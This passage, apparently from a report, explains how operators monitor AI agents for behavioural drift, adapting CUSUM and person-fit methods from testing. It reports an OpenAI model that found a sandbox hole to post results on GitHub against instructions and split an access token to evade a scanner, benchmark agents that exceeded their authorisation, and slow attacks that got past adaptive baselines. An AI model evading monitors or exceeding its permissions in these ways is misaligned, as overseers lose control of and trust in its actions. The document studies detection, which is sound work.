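The operator must also decide whether the baseline should change as the agent does. In the Claude Code dispute, the number of files read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. If that ratio fell by 5% a week, it would reach 2.0 after 23 weeks, but a monitor that flags drops of more than 10% from the previous week would never raise a flag. A monitor with the same threshold that compares each week with the first would raise one after three weeks.

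But the ratio might have fallen because a better search tool now finds the right file at once. The monitor with the fixed baseline would then keep flagging this improvement every week.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a baseline that updates itself from users' feedback. The program works with coding agents, but it scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. It compares each prompt with short examples of good practice and of known mistakes:

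score = similarity to the three closest good examples − similarity to the three closest mistakes

Each similarity is a weighted average over the three examples. If the score is low enough, the program adds a warning to what the agent reads. The user can mark the warning as right or wrong. When the program updates its examples, it adds prompts that caused false alarms to the examples of good practice. It also multiplies a mistake's weight by 0.7 if the mistake triggered a false alarm. For each correct warning, it multiplies the weight by 1.1, so it takes four correct warnings to make up for one false alarm.

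This is reasonable if users judge the warnings carefully. But if a user in a hurry dismissed several warnings about prompts such as "deploy now, test later", the program would propose those prompts as examples of good practice. Similar prompts would then be less likely to cause a warning.

As a safeguard, Wang accepts an update automatically only if it raises the AUROC on a fixed set of 100 prompts by more than 0.005. With 50 good prompts and 50 bad ones, there are 2,500 pairs to compare, so ranking 13 more pairs correctly is enough, and a change in one prompt's score could do that. Wang had also already used errors on this set to write ten of the examples of mistakes. Above all, the test can't detect a harmful change that affects only kinds of prompts missing from the set. Wang tried the feedback process only on synthetic warnings and has not yet studied it over a long period with real users,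 so there is no evidence on whether it accepts harmful changes that happen slowly.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj prefer a fixed baseline that people have checked. For the riskiest agents, the operator collects the written reasoning from at least 500 approved test runs, and a validation team must mark at least a tenth of the samples as acceptable. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The operator averages these lists and compares the result with the average of the latest 100 runs:

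drift = 1 − cosine similarity(baseline average, recent average)

The result is zero if the two averages point in the same direction. The threshold has to allow for chance variation in both averages. A common shortcut is to set it by splitting the 500 baseline runs in half and measuring how much the halves differ. In simulations, this shortcut flagged about 90% of the unchanged high-risk agents when the target was 5%.

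The threshold based on the two halves was too low because their averages used different numbers of runs from those in the real comparison. Chance variation is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or 50% more, for the real comparison. Because each list contained 128 numbers, the amount of chance drift hardly varied from one sample to the next, so almost every unchanged agent exceeded the threshold. Resampling 500 runs for one average and 100 for the other solved the problem.

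With the corrected threshold, the monitor classified all 17 simulated agents correctly, flagging the seven that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. But the test was easy, because the "reasoning" consisted of random numbers and the drifting agents all received one large, sudden shift that put them at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. With only ten unchanged agents, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj did not test slow drift, real traces or harmless changes such as a new tool, and they acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

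The baseline is fixed only until the supplier releases a new model version. The operator must then suspend the agent and replace the baseline, because the new model may express the same reasoning differently. This avoids many meaningless flags, but it could let harmful change accumulate across versions if reviewers approve each small step. Keeping the old baselines doesn't help much if the versions aren't comparable. A better safeguard is to give every version the same fixed tasks and judge the results by a standard that doesn't depend on the previous version.

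### A standard and a record

Statistics can show that 0.5 points of a rise came from the monitor and 0.3 from the agent or its workload. To call the change legitimate, the operator also needs a record of what people authorised and a standard for what the agent should do.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose keeping part of that record in a registry, which stores every approved version of an agent's instructions with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Each time one of the riskiest agents runs, software compares the stored hash with the hash of the instructions in use. If they differ, it suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. The software also checks every hour whether the supplier has changed the model. The same record could include the agent's tools, its memory and the monitor, with the date of each change.

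An authorised change can still be bad. Florida approved its tougher scoring rules a year before the results came out, and Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default reasoning, then reversed the decision. Judging these changes requires a standard, such as how many faulty edits are acceptable for a faster answer.

The record can also make an unintended change look legitimate. Someone who found a change in Claude Code's behaviour on March 26 could have attributed it to that day's approved release and stopped looking, missing the bug in the release that caused it. The record therefore needs to state what each change should do, so that the operator can check whether the agent's behaviour changed in that way and no other.

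## How can change be caught in a running stream without constant alarms?

If an operator tests a stable agent for change once, at the 1% level, the chance of a false alarm is 1%. If the operator repeats the test every day for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^365, or 97%. With 1,000 stable agents, the operator should expect ten false alarms a day. Methods for testing many raters at once don't solve this, because they correct a complete batch of results, while monitoring keeps producing new ones.

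A stricter daily threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss small, lasting changes. Ten slightly bad days in a row can be stronger evidence than one very bad day, but a test applied to each day separately can't combine evidence across days.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from one day to the next. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and factories use it to monitor the quality of their products. The rule is:

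C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the day's result, measured in standard deviations above the normal average. The allowance k, subtracted every day, keeps ordinary noise from building up. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it. When it exceeds a threshold h, the operator gets an alarm.

Suppose a monitor normally flags about 100 of 10,000 sessions a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A day with 112 flags then has an x of 1.2. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten days might look like this:

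| Day | Flags | x | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 103 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 104 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 116 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 109 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 114 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 118 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 107 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 115 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

A daily test at the 1% level would need 124 flags to raise an alarm, and no day reaches that. The sum crosses 5 and raises an alarm on day 10, but the change probably began earlier. Wan and Keller (2023), in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, relay advice to look back to the point before the alarm where the sum was closest to zero. Here that is day 2, so the operator should start looking for a cause around day 3.

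This version detects only increases. To detect decreases as well, the operator runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

### How long until an alarm?

A stream has no end, so any fixed threshold will eventually produce a false alarm. The useful question is how long that takes. The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The software company SAS publishes standard values for independent, normally distributed data. For k = 0.5, they are, in days:

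| Threshold h | No change | Rise of 0.5 SD | Rise of 1 SD | Rise of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

With h = 5, the 1,000 stable agents would cause about one false alarm a day instead of ten. Raising h by 1 cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by only two days. By a standard approximation, setting h to 11 would reduce false alarms to about one a year across all 1,000 agents, and detecting the same rise would take 22 days.

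A daily test with a threshold of 3.07 standard deviations has the same average time between false alarms as the CUSUM with h = 5. The daily test would take 52 days on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation, compared with 10.4 for the CUSUM. It is slightly faster for a rise of three standard deviations (2.1 days against 2.6), so many operators will want to use both.

The best k is half the size of the change the operator most wants to detect, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides. The SAS values show how choosing k for the wrong size delays detection. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, a rise of half a standard deviation takes 29 days to detect, and a rise of three standard deviations takes 3.5 days. With k = 1 and h = 2.5, which gives about as many false alarms, the delays are 68 and 1.9 days.

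The time between false alarms varies a lot around its average. In a simulation by the software vendor SigmaXL, a CUSUM that averaged about 370 observations between false alarms had a median of 255. Even with an average of 931 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days is about 10%.

### Examinees who change partway through a test

Psychometricians adopted CUSUM for adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question to match its current estimate of the examinee's ability. The examinee then has roughly even odds of answering most questions correctly, and such questions contribute almost nothing to l_z. A CUSUM can still use them because it depends on the order of the answers. It adds up the residuals, X − P, so a long run of wrong answers produces a large negative sum.

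In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing*, van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2001) found that CUSUM statistics detected more aberrant examinees than other person-fit statistics did. False-positive rates were close to the intended rates as long as the test had enough groups of items and the groups were not too small. Grouping matters because a single right or wrong answer is far from normally distributed, so the usual threshold h does not apply to it. In *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000), results from groups of ten or more items were close to normally distributed, while sums over single items needed thresholds from simulation.

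Wan and Keller simulated 10,000 normal examinees taking a 40-item test, recorded the highest and lowest sum each one reached, and set the limits so that 2.5% crossed the upper limit and 2.5% crossed the lower. The limits came to about 4.6 answers above or below expectation. About 5% of normal examinees are therefore flagged over the whole test, however many times the sum is checked.

On a short test, a change may be too small for a CUSUM with these limits to catch. Suppose an examinee has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly but runs out of time and guesses on the last ten, with a 20% chance on each. Guessing lowers the expected score by only three correct answers, so the CUSUM would often miss it.

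Change-point analysis is an alternative when the whole record is available. It tries every place where the answers could be split in two and finds the split with the biggest difference in performance. *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing* proposed three statistics of this kind for abrupt changes during a test. For the examinee who ran out of time, the expected result at the correct split is

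z = (0.5 − 0.2) / √(0.25/30 + 0.25/10) = 1.6

This falls short of the usual 1.96, and the cut-off must be even higher because the analysis tries many splits. Ten answers are too few, but an agent's operator has an advantage because evidence keeps arriving for as long as the fault lasts.

Another version of CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios instead of residuals. If a monitor normally flags 1% of sessions and would flag 2% after a harmful change, each flag adds log(0.02/0.01), or 0.69, to the sum, and each unflagged session subtracts about 0.01. In *A CUSUM to detect person misfit*, Tendeiro and Meijer (2012) point out that such a sum is optimal only to the extent that the analyst has accurately modelled both normal and aberrant behaviour.

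### A safety classifier that meets new attacks

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use likelihood-ratio sums to monitor a safety classifier, a model that labels each exchange between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Live traffic has no human labels, so they trained small statistical models to estimate, from the classifier's internal state, how likely each verdict is to agree with the company's policy. Their monitor counts how often this estimate falls below 50% and below 95%, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts, which makes four sums.

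Sandoval and Topcu set the thresholds by replaying ordinary traffic. They drew 4,000 streams of 19,000 exchanges each from a pool of 2,000 exchanges, and chose thresholds that met a false-alarm allowance of 30%. They then tested the monitor on ten categories of harm that the small models had not seen. In each run, the share of traffic from one new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges.

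The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median share of 11.5% of exchanges. About 7,300 exchanges had passed since the rise began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. The monitor gave 14 false alarms on 90 clean streams, or 16%. That is well within the allowance, but a company with 19,000 exchanges a day would get a false alarm about once a week. The 90 streams were variations on one stream, so they are weak evidence about other traffic.

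A simpler monitor, which compared the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones, also detected every attack. Its median was 13.4%, or about 1,200 exchanges later, and it raised no false alarms on the clean streams. It may well be the better choice for an operator with few reviewers.

### Calibrating on whole histories

Sandoval and Topcu set their thresholds for a whole stream at once. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured what can happen when thresholds are not set this way in *ConfGuard*, which monitors agents that schedule industrial maintenance. In the main test, a model predicted how many operating cycles a jet engine had left from its last 30 cycles of sensor readings. An engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it cannot fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. ConfGuard therefore compares each prediction with the recent ones it has accepted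 for that engine and sends the case to a person if they conflict.

ConfGuard was meant to flag at most 5% of the predictions for engines under no attack, but it flagged 14.0% with a history of five predictions and thresholds calibrated prediction by prediction. Consecutive predictions share 29 of their 30 cycles of data, so errors come in runs. The monitor also makes the runs longer because it leaves rejected predictions out of the history. If the predictions have really moved, it compares the next ones with outdated values and may reject those too. In the worst-affected tenth of engines, it flagged at least a third of the predictions.

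Arunkumar and colleagues then ran the complete monitor over each engine's whole history and widened the thresholds until

(sum of the engines' flagged shares + 1) / (number of engines + 1) ≤ 0.05

This required widening the thresholds by 40% to 44% and lowered the rate to 3.4% on engines not used for the calibration. With a history of 30 predictions, the original thresholds already met the target, with a rate of 2.7%.

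The formula adds 1 to allow for the new engine, so the method needs at least 19 engines for a 5% target, even if it flags nothing on any of them. For an agent, one engine's history might correspond to a full week of traffic, in which case an operator with ten weeks of records could not calibrate to 5% this way. The guarantee is an average over engines, and it assumes that new engines resemble the old ones. When Arunkumar and colleagues broke that assumption in a simulation, the average stayed at 4.0%, but one of the ten repetitions reached 6.1%.

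### How agent data break the assumptions

The published run lengths assume that each day is independent of the last. Agents' days often aren't, because a large project or an unusual customer can affect a whole week. If each day's flag count has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, a total over many days has about three times the variance it would have if the days were independent. By a rough approximation, the rule with h = 5 would then give a false alarm every month or two instead of every two and a half years. The operator can set h by replaying normal traffic, but only in long, unbroken stretches, because shuffling the days would break up the runs that cause the false alarms.

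Small counts also cause false alarms. An agent with 100 sessions a day and a 1% flag rate averages one flag a day. By chance, it will get four or more flags on about one day in 53. Four flags is three standard deviations above the average, a level that would be reached only about one day in 740 if the counts were normally distributed. Weekly totals would help, but they would delay the alarm.

Bursts of similar tasks can look like a change in the agent. In the earlier example, extra database work alone raised the flag rate from 1.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 sessions a day, that is a rise from 150 flags to 180, or about 2.5 standard deviations. A CUSUM would raise an alarm in about three days, although the agent has not changed. The operator can prevent this by calculating each day's expected flags from that day's mix of tasks and adding up only the excess.

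A baseline estimated from 16 independent days has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. According to the SAS values, a baseline that is too low by that amount cuts the average time between false alarms from 931 days to 142. If it is too high by the same amount, detecting a rise of one standard deviation takes 17 days instead of 10.4.

Sandoval and Topcu ran into this problem when they adapted another method, ATC, which counts verdicts the classifier is unsure about. Such verdicts made up 6.1% of the traffic used for calibration and 7.3% of later clean traffic. Across 19,000 exchanges, that gap adds up to about 230 extra cases, and ATC gave a false alarm on all 90 clean streams. Their own monitor ignores increases that uncertainty in the baseline could explain.

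Labels usually arrive late. If reviewers take two weeks to confirm whether a flagged session was deviant, a CUSUM of confirmed cases needs about 24 days instead of 10 to detect a rise of one standard deviation. Recent days also look better than they are because some of their deviant sessions have not been confirmed yet. The operator can avoid this bias by giving each day the same time for review, for instance by counting only the cases confirmed within 14 days. Signals that need no labels are faster, but Sandoval and Topcu warn that a classifier's accuracy can fall without changing the counts their monitor uses.

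### Sudden, gradual and intermittent change

These methods work best on sudden, lasting changes. A CUSUM finds small ones in days or weeks, a daily test finds large ones almost at once, and change-point analysis can later estimate when the change happened. When the operator has a record of releases, as Anthropic did for Claude Code, testing only the release dates is more likely to detect a real change than testing every date as a possible change point.

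Gradual change takes longer to detect. Suppose the average number of flags rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day. For the first ten days the rise is smaller than k, so the sum doesn't tend to grow. Ignoring noise, it crosses 5 on about day 24, when the average is already 1.2 standard deviations too high. Change-point analysis will probably detect such a gradual rise eventually, but the single date it gives will be misleading.

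Gradual change can also go undetected when the baseline keeps updating, as in the example of files read per edit. Arunkumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who lowered the engine predictions a little at a time. ConfGuard accepted each step, added it to the history, and never intervened before the first harmful decision. The attacker could make the agent order immediate maintenance at 64% of the points where the engine was healthy. Sandoval and Topcu updated their baseline after each repair to include the latest attack. In two of five sequences of attacks, earlier attacks made up 42% and 54% of the baseline, and the next new attack raised no alarm.

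CUSUM is poor at detecting intermittent faults. Suppose a fault adds three standard deviations to the flag count on one day in twenty. Each bad day adds about 2.5 to the sum. The sum then falls by an average of 0.5 a day and is usually back near zero long before the next bad day. The daily test with a threshold of 3.07 catches 47% of the bad days, so it finds the fault after about six weeks on average. Change-point analysis would probably miss it, because the averages before and after any split are nearly the same.

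A fault that looks intermittent is often constant within one kind of session. The Claude Code bug of March 26 could look like noise in a count of all sessions, but a separate CUSUM for sessions resumed after a long break would have shown a sudden, lasting change. But the operator has to decide in advance which kinds of session to track separately, and each additional CUSUM produces its own false alarms.

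## What should happen after a flag?

A flag shows only that a case would be improbable if everything were normal. Such a case can have very different causes, which need different responses. Bracey and Rudner's list of causes, given earlier, begins with five kinds of examinee that Wright named in 1977: sleepers, fumblers, plodders, guessers and cheaters. The table shows the signs that these five and two other causes from the list might leave in the answers, and what other evidence could confirm each cause.

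| Examinee | Likely pattern | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper, who gets bored | Easy items wrong late in the test | Very quick answers near the end |
| Fumbler, whom the format confuses | Easy items wrong at the start | Normal results after practice |
| Plodder, who works too slowly | Last items blank | Long times on every item |
| Guesser | Some hard items right by luck | Quick answers to hard items |
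| Cheater | Many hard items right | The same answers as a neighbour or a leaked key |
| Misaligned answer sheet | Near-chance results from one row onward | Answers match the key when moved by a row |
| Unfamiliar language | Wordy items wrong | Better results in the examinee's first language |

A low l_z is consistent with every row of the table. Because l_z doesn't depend on the order of the answers, it can't even distinguish a sleeper from a fumbler.

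A misaligned answer sheet is the easiest cause to confirm because, unlike boredom or slow work, it leaves answers that mostly match the key once they are shifted back into place. Suppose an examinee skips a row after question 20 of a 40-question test with four options per question. A reviewer moves the later answers up by one row, and 16 of the 19 that can be checked now match the key. Chance alone would produce a match that good about once in ten million times.

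Bracey and Rudner describe two experiments that show how hard it is to infer the cause of misfit. Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka taught students to add signed numbers by two different methods. The groups' average scores on a later test did not differ significantly, but their person-fit indices did. An analyst who saw only the indices would have had no reason to suspect the teaching. Schmitt and Crocker found that the relationship between test anxiety and misfit depended on ability. Calm students misfitted more than anxious ones if they were able and less if they were weak, and in the middle of the ability range anxiety and misfit were unrelated.

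A flag can be statistically correct even when the examinee did not cheat. If 60 examinees in 1,000 have a harmless reason for misfit, 5 have cheated, and the statistic detects both groups equally well, only one in 13 of the correctly flagged examinees has cheated. The statistic will also falsely flag some people who answered normally.

### Before a programme cancels a score

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the main professional code for testing in the United States, sets out what a testing programme should do when it may cancel a score for suspected misconduct. The programme should explain to the examinee what kind of evidence it uses and how it investigates. It should also give the examinee a prompt chance to argue that the score should stand, access to the evidence on request, and a fair way to resolve the dispute, such as an appeal.

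Under test-security guidance, a flag also needs corroboration, such as a seating plan, an invigilator's report or a record of erased answers, and someone then has to review all the evidence together. Corroboration is powerful when it is independent of the flag. Suppose a flag leaves a 15% chance that an examinee cheated, as in the earlier example of agent sessions. If an invigilator's report provides independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 20, the chance rises to 78%. A second person-fit statistic computed from the same answers would add far less, because it would mostly repeat the first.

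A testing programme can also decide that a score is unsound without deciding that anyone cheated. A score is a poor measure of ability if the candidate marked answers in the wrong rows or worked too slowly to finish. A retest is often the fairest response in such cases, since it provides new evidence without anyone being accused.

Cancelling scores usually has little effect on group results. If a programme cancels 1% of scores, and 90% of those were passes compared with 70% of the rest, the overall pass rate falls from 70.2% to 70.0%. The examinees who lose their scores bear nearly all of the effect, which is a good reason to give each of them a hearing.

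Removing many cases is riskier. Bracey and Rudner describe a 1981 study by Doss of fifth-graders in Chapter 1, a federal programme for disadvantaged pupils. Doss removed the worst-fitting 10%, 20% and 30% of students, and predictions from the pretest became more accurate each time. But a quarter of the students had scored at or below chance, and after the last removal only 13% of the Chapter 1 students were left. The test suited these children badly, and removing the misfits made the data tidier by excluding most of the children the programme was for.

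### Does feedback correct a rater?

A programme that flags a rater can retrain them, give them feedback, adjust their scores or stop using them. Weigle's *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (1998) compared 16 raters of an English placement test before and after training. Most became more consistent, and the gap between experienced and inexperienced raters narrowed, but significant differences in severity remained. Knoch's *Investigating the Effectiveness of Individualized Feedback to Rating Behavior* (2011) followed raters who received personal feedback over several rounds of an examination and found that the feedback had little effect on their ratings.

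Training leaves some differences in severity between raters, but a many-facet Rasch model can adjust for them. The model can't correct erratic scores, though training seems to help with those. It therefore makes sense to adjust for severity and retrain raters only when they are inconsistent.

Feedback can also look effective when it has done nothing. Suppose raters' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits around zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15. A rater with an estimate of 0.60 has an expected true severity of only 0.38, because the programme flagged the rater for an extreme estimate, and part of that estimate is probably measurement error. At the next check this rater will on average appear 0.22 logits more lenient, even without feedback. To measure the effect of feedback, the programme would have to delay it for a randomly chosen half of the flagged raters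 and compare the two halves. An operator who patches an agent after an unusually bad week needs the same kind of comparison to tell whether the patch worked.

### Why did the agent overstep?

Agents that exceed their authority pose a similar problem of attribution. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that went beyond what a task permitted although no attacker had told them to. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searched a manager's mailbox for extra material. (Despite the name, this "drift" happens within one session and is not a change in the agent over time.)

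The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. A rule detects violations by comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls. The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks committed violations in 43% to 61% of runs. These violations were rarely necessary, since 86% of the tasks were completed without one in at least one run by some model.

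To find out why, Cao and colleagues took 600 runs with violations from three models and had three language-model judges examine the first violation in each, with the identity of the model that produced the run hidden. By majority vote, 85.4% of the violations served the task with no competing evidence of error, and another 12.0% served the task but also showed signs of error. The agents may have knowingly overreached to be helpful, but these judgments don't establish that.

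The judges' agreement does not support such a firm conclusion. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the reasons for failure it was 0.085, so the judges were less than a tenth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The split between 85.4% and 12.0% appears to depend on that judgement, and other judges might well have divided the cases differently.

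The judges agreed 92.4% of the time on whether the violation served the task, but kappa was only 0.045. Both numbers can be right because two judges who each gave the same one of two labels to 96% of cases at random would agree about 92% of the time. Gwet's AC1, an index less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.921 for the same data. The low kappa is consistent with the finding that most violations served the task, but it means the judges could not agree on which ones were the exceptions, and those are the cases an investigator would most want to find.

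The benchmark's builders also wrote the shortcuts to be useful, which makes that finding more likely. No human checked the judges' labels. Cao and colleagues call the annotation exploratory and say it is not evidence of hidden intent.

Some flags may come from errors in the benchmark. When one person audited 20 of the tasks, six failed the check that the permitted path worked. Some entries in the list of forbidden calls also left out a required argument, which could make the rule match calls that it shouldn't. A flagged agent may have overreached, misread its instructions, forgotten them, or done nothing wrong.

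### OpenAI's path from alert to person

In March 2026 OpenAI described a language model that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of traces and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. If there were 20 million traces, that is one alert in 20,000. An alert from a test is a correct detection, but it isn't evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. To measure that, an operator has to record the tests in advance and subtract the alerts they cause.

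By October the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while producing its output). The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probes take almost no extra compute, as *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) explains. A model that reviews the activity sits above the probes, followed by an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

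This order keeps costs down because each layer checks only what the previous one passed on. If the probes passed on 1% of a million sessions and each of the next three layers passed on a tenth of what it received, people would see ten cases. But if each of the four layers also kept only 90% of the truly deviant sessions it received, and their misses were independent, 66% of those sessions would reach a person. The early layers therefore have to pass on doubtful cases, because later layers can't recover what they drop. OpenAI also samples unflagged traffic at random, which can reveal missed cases, though a small sample has the limits described earlier.

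According to SecurityWeek's August 2026 report on OpenAI's security changes, high-priority alerts immediately page the security and research teams. Responders must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This reverses the burden of proof in testing, where the programme needs evidence before it cancels a score. The difference is defensible because a paused session can usually continue later, whereas an applicant who loses a score may miss a year of university. A fast agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes, so the rule suits slow harms better than sudden ones.

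### Pause first, then ask

An earlier design acts sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, but OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the barrier around its working environment, and submitted its results on GitHub.

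In another case, a scanner blocked the model's use of an access token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI stopped internal access, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. Users know what they asked for, so they can often clear up a misunderstanding in seconds. But they also want the job finished, and they may not be the ones who would be harmed. For example, the user whose agent searched a manager's mailbox might be happy with the draft. For actions that affect other people, someone other than the user should probably have to approve the restart.

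The two incidents also seem to have had different causes. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Poor memory could explain the result posted in the wrong place, but not the split token, because the model wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner.

### Matching the response to the evidence

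A pause is one of several possible responses, which differ in what they cost when the flag is false and in how easily the operator can undo them:

| Response | Cost if the flag is false | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Almost none | Nothing to undo, but it prevents no harm |
| Sample more of the agent's sessions | Reviewers' time | Yes |
| Pause the session | A delay for one user | Usually, unless the work was urgent |
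| Restrict tools or access | Lost work in many sessions | Yes, but the lost work stays lost |
| Retrain the model | Weeks of effort and possible side effects | Only by going back to the old version |

A rough calculation shows how much evidence each response needs. Suppose a deviant session does damage that takes 200 hours to repair, and the response would prevent all of it. A pause that takes half an hour is worthwhile if the chance of deviance is above 0.5/200, or 0.25%. A week of restrictions that takes up 50 hours of users' time requires a chance above 25%. With the 15% precision of the earlier example, a flag would justify the pause but not the restrictions. Retraining that takes 2,000 hours is worthwhile only if the operator expects it to prevent at least ten such sessions, so it requires evidence of a lasting fault.

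Running the task again is an easy way to get that evidence. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. For the three models that overstepped most, tasks that led to at least one violation did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A fault that recurs this often is unlikely to be a fluke. OpenAI checked its repairs by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. Judging the attempt rather than the outcome might have led to a higher severity rating.

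Restrictions need to be tested for their effect on task completion as well as on violations, because an agent that does less also oversteps less. When Cao and colleagues made one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, plan its work before carrying it out, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of violation-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. Overall, the share of runs that were both successful and free of violations fell from 37% to about 21%, a decline that an operator who watched only the flags would have missed.

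The most drastic responses slow down even a large company. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who says that taking down the long-running model reduced the company's own acceleration. His newsletter also quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold.

If an action can't be reversed, the check has to come before it. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Logging or extra sampling would not have helped.

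### When reviews feed back into the monitor

Operators use reviewers' verdicts to adjust the monitor as well as to settle individual cases, so a reviewer's lapse can become a lasting fault in the monitor. If a tired reviewer recognises only 60% of the 18 deviant sessions in the earlier example, the monitor will look less precise than it is, and the operator may raise the threshold. If the operator also retrains the monitor on the verdicts, the training data will include about seven deviant sessions labelled normal.

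Even perfect reviewers would miss some cases, because they see only what the monitor flags. Suppose agents steal data in 100 sessions and disable safety checks in another 100, and the monitor catches 80 of the thefts and 20 of the disabled checks. Thefts then make up 80% of the confirmed cases. A monitor retrained on those cases might catch 90 thefts and 10 disabled checks in the next period, and disabled checks would appear to have become rare. Labels from randomly chosen unflagged sessions can break this feedback loop. The operator should keep some of those labels out of the training data to test the retrained monitor fairly.

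Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the monitor. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose an AI system's failures from how users respond to it. A user's protest can corroborate a flag, much as an invigilator's report does. The absence of a protest means little, since users don't complain about problems they didn't notice. Having reviewers record a first opinion before they see the monitor's explanation may also help, since the explanation could steer them towards agreeing with the monitor.

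Retraining the agent on flags carries a different risk, because an agent rewarded for triggering no alarms can earn the reward either by behaving well or by hiding its behaviour better. Mowshowitz similarly argues that learning from incidents works if the developer finds the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves the danger in place.

OpenAI says the first version of its July safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned them to interrupt less without weakening them. Users in a hurry could distort such tuning, as with Nautilus Compass. Suppose a monitor pauses 100 sessions, 15 of them deviant, and users resume 95, including 12 of the deviant ones. If the operator counts every resumed session as a false alarm, the monitor's precision appears to be 5% instead of 15%. The operator should therefore record the user's decision to resume separately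 from the judgment of whether the flag was correct, and leave that judgment to someone who isn't waiting for the job to finish.
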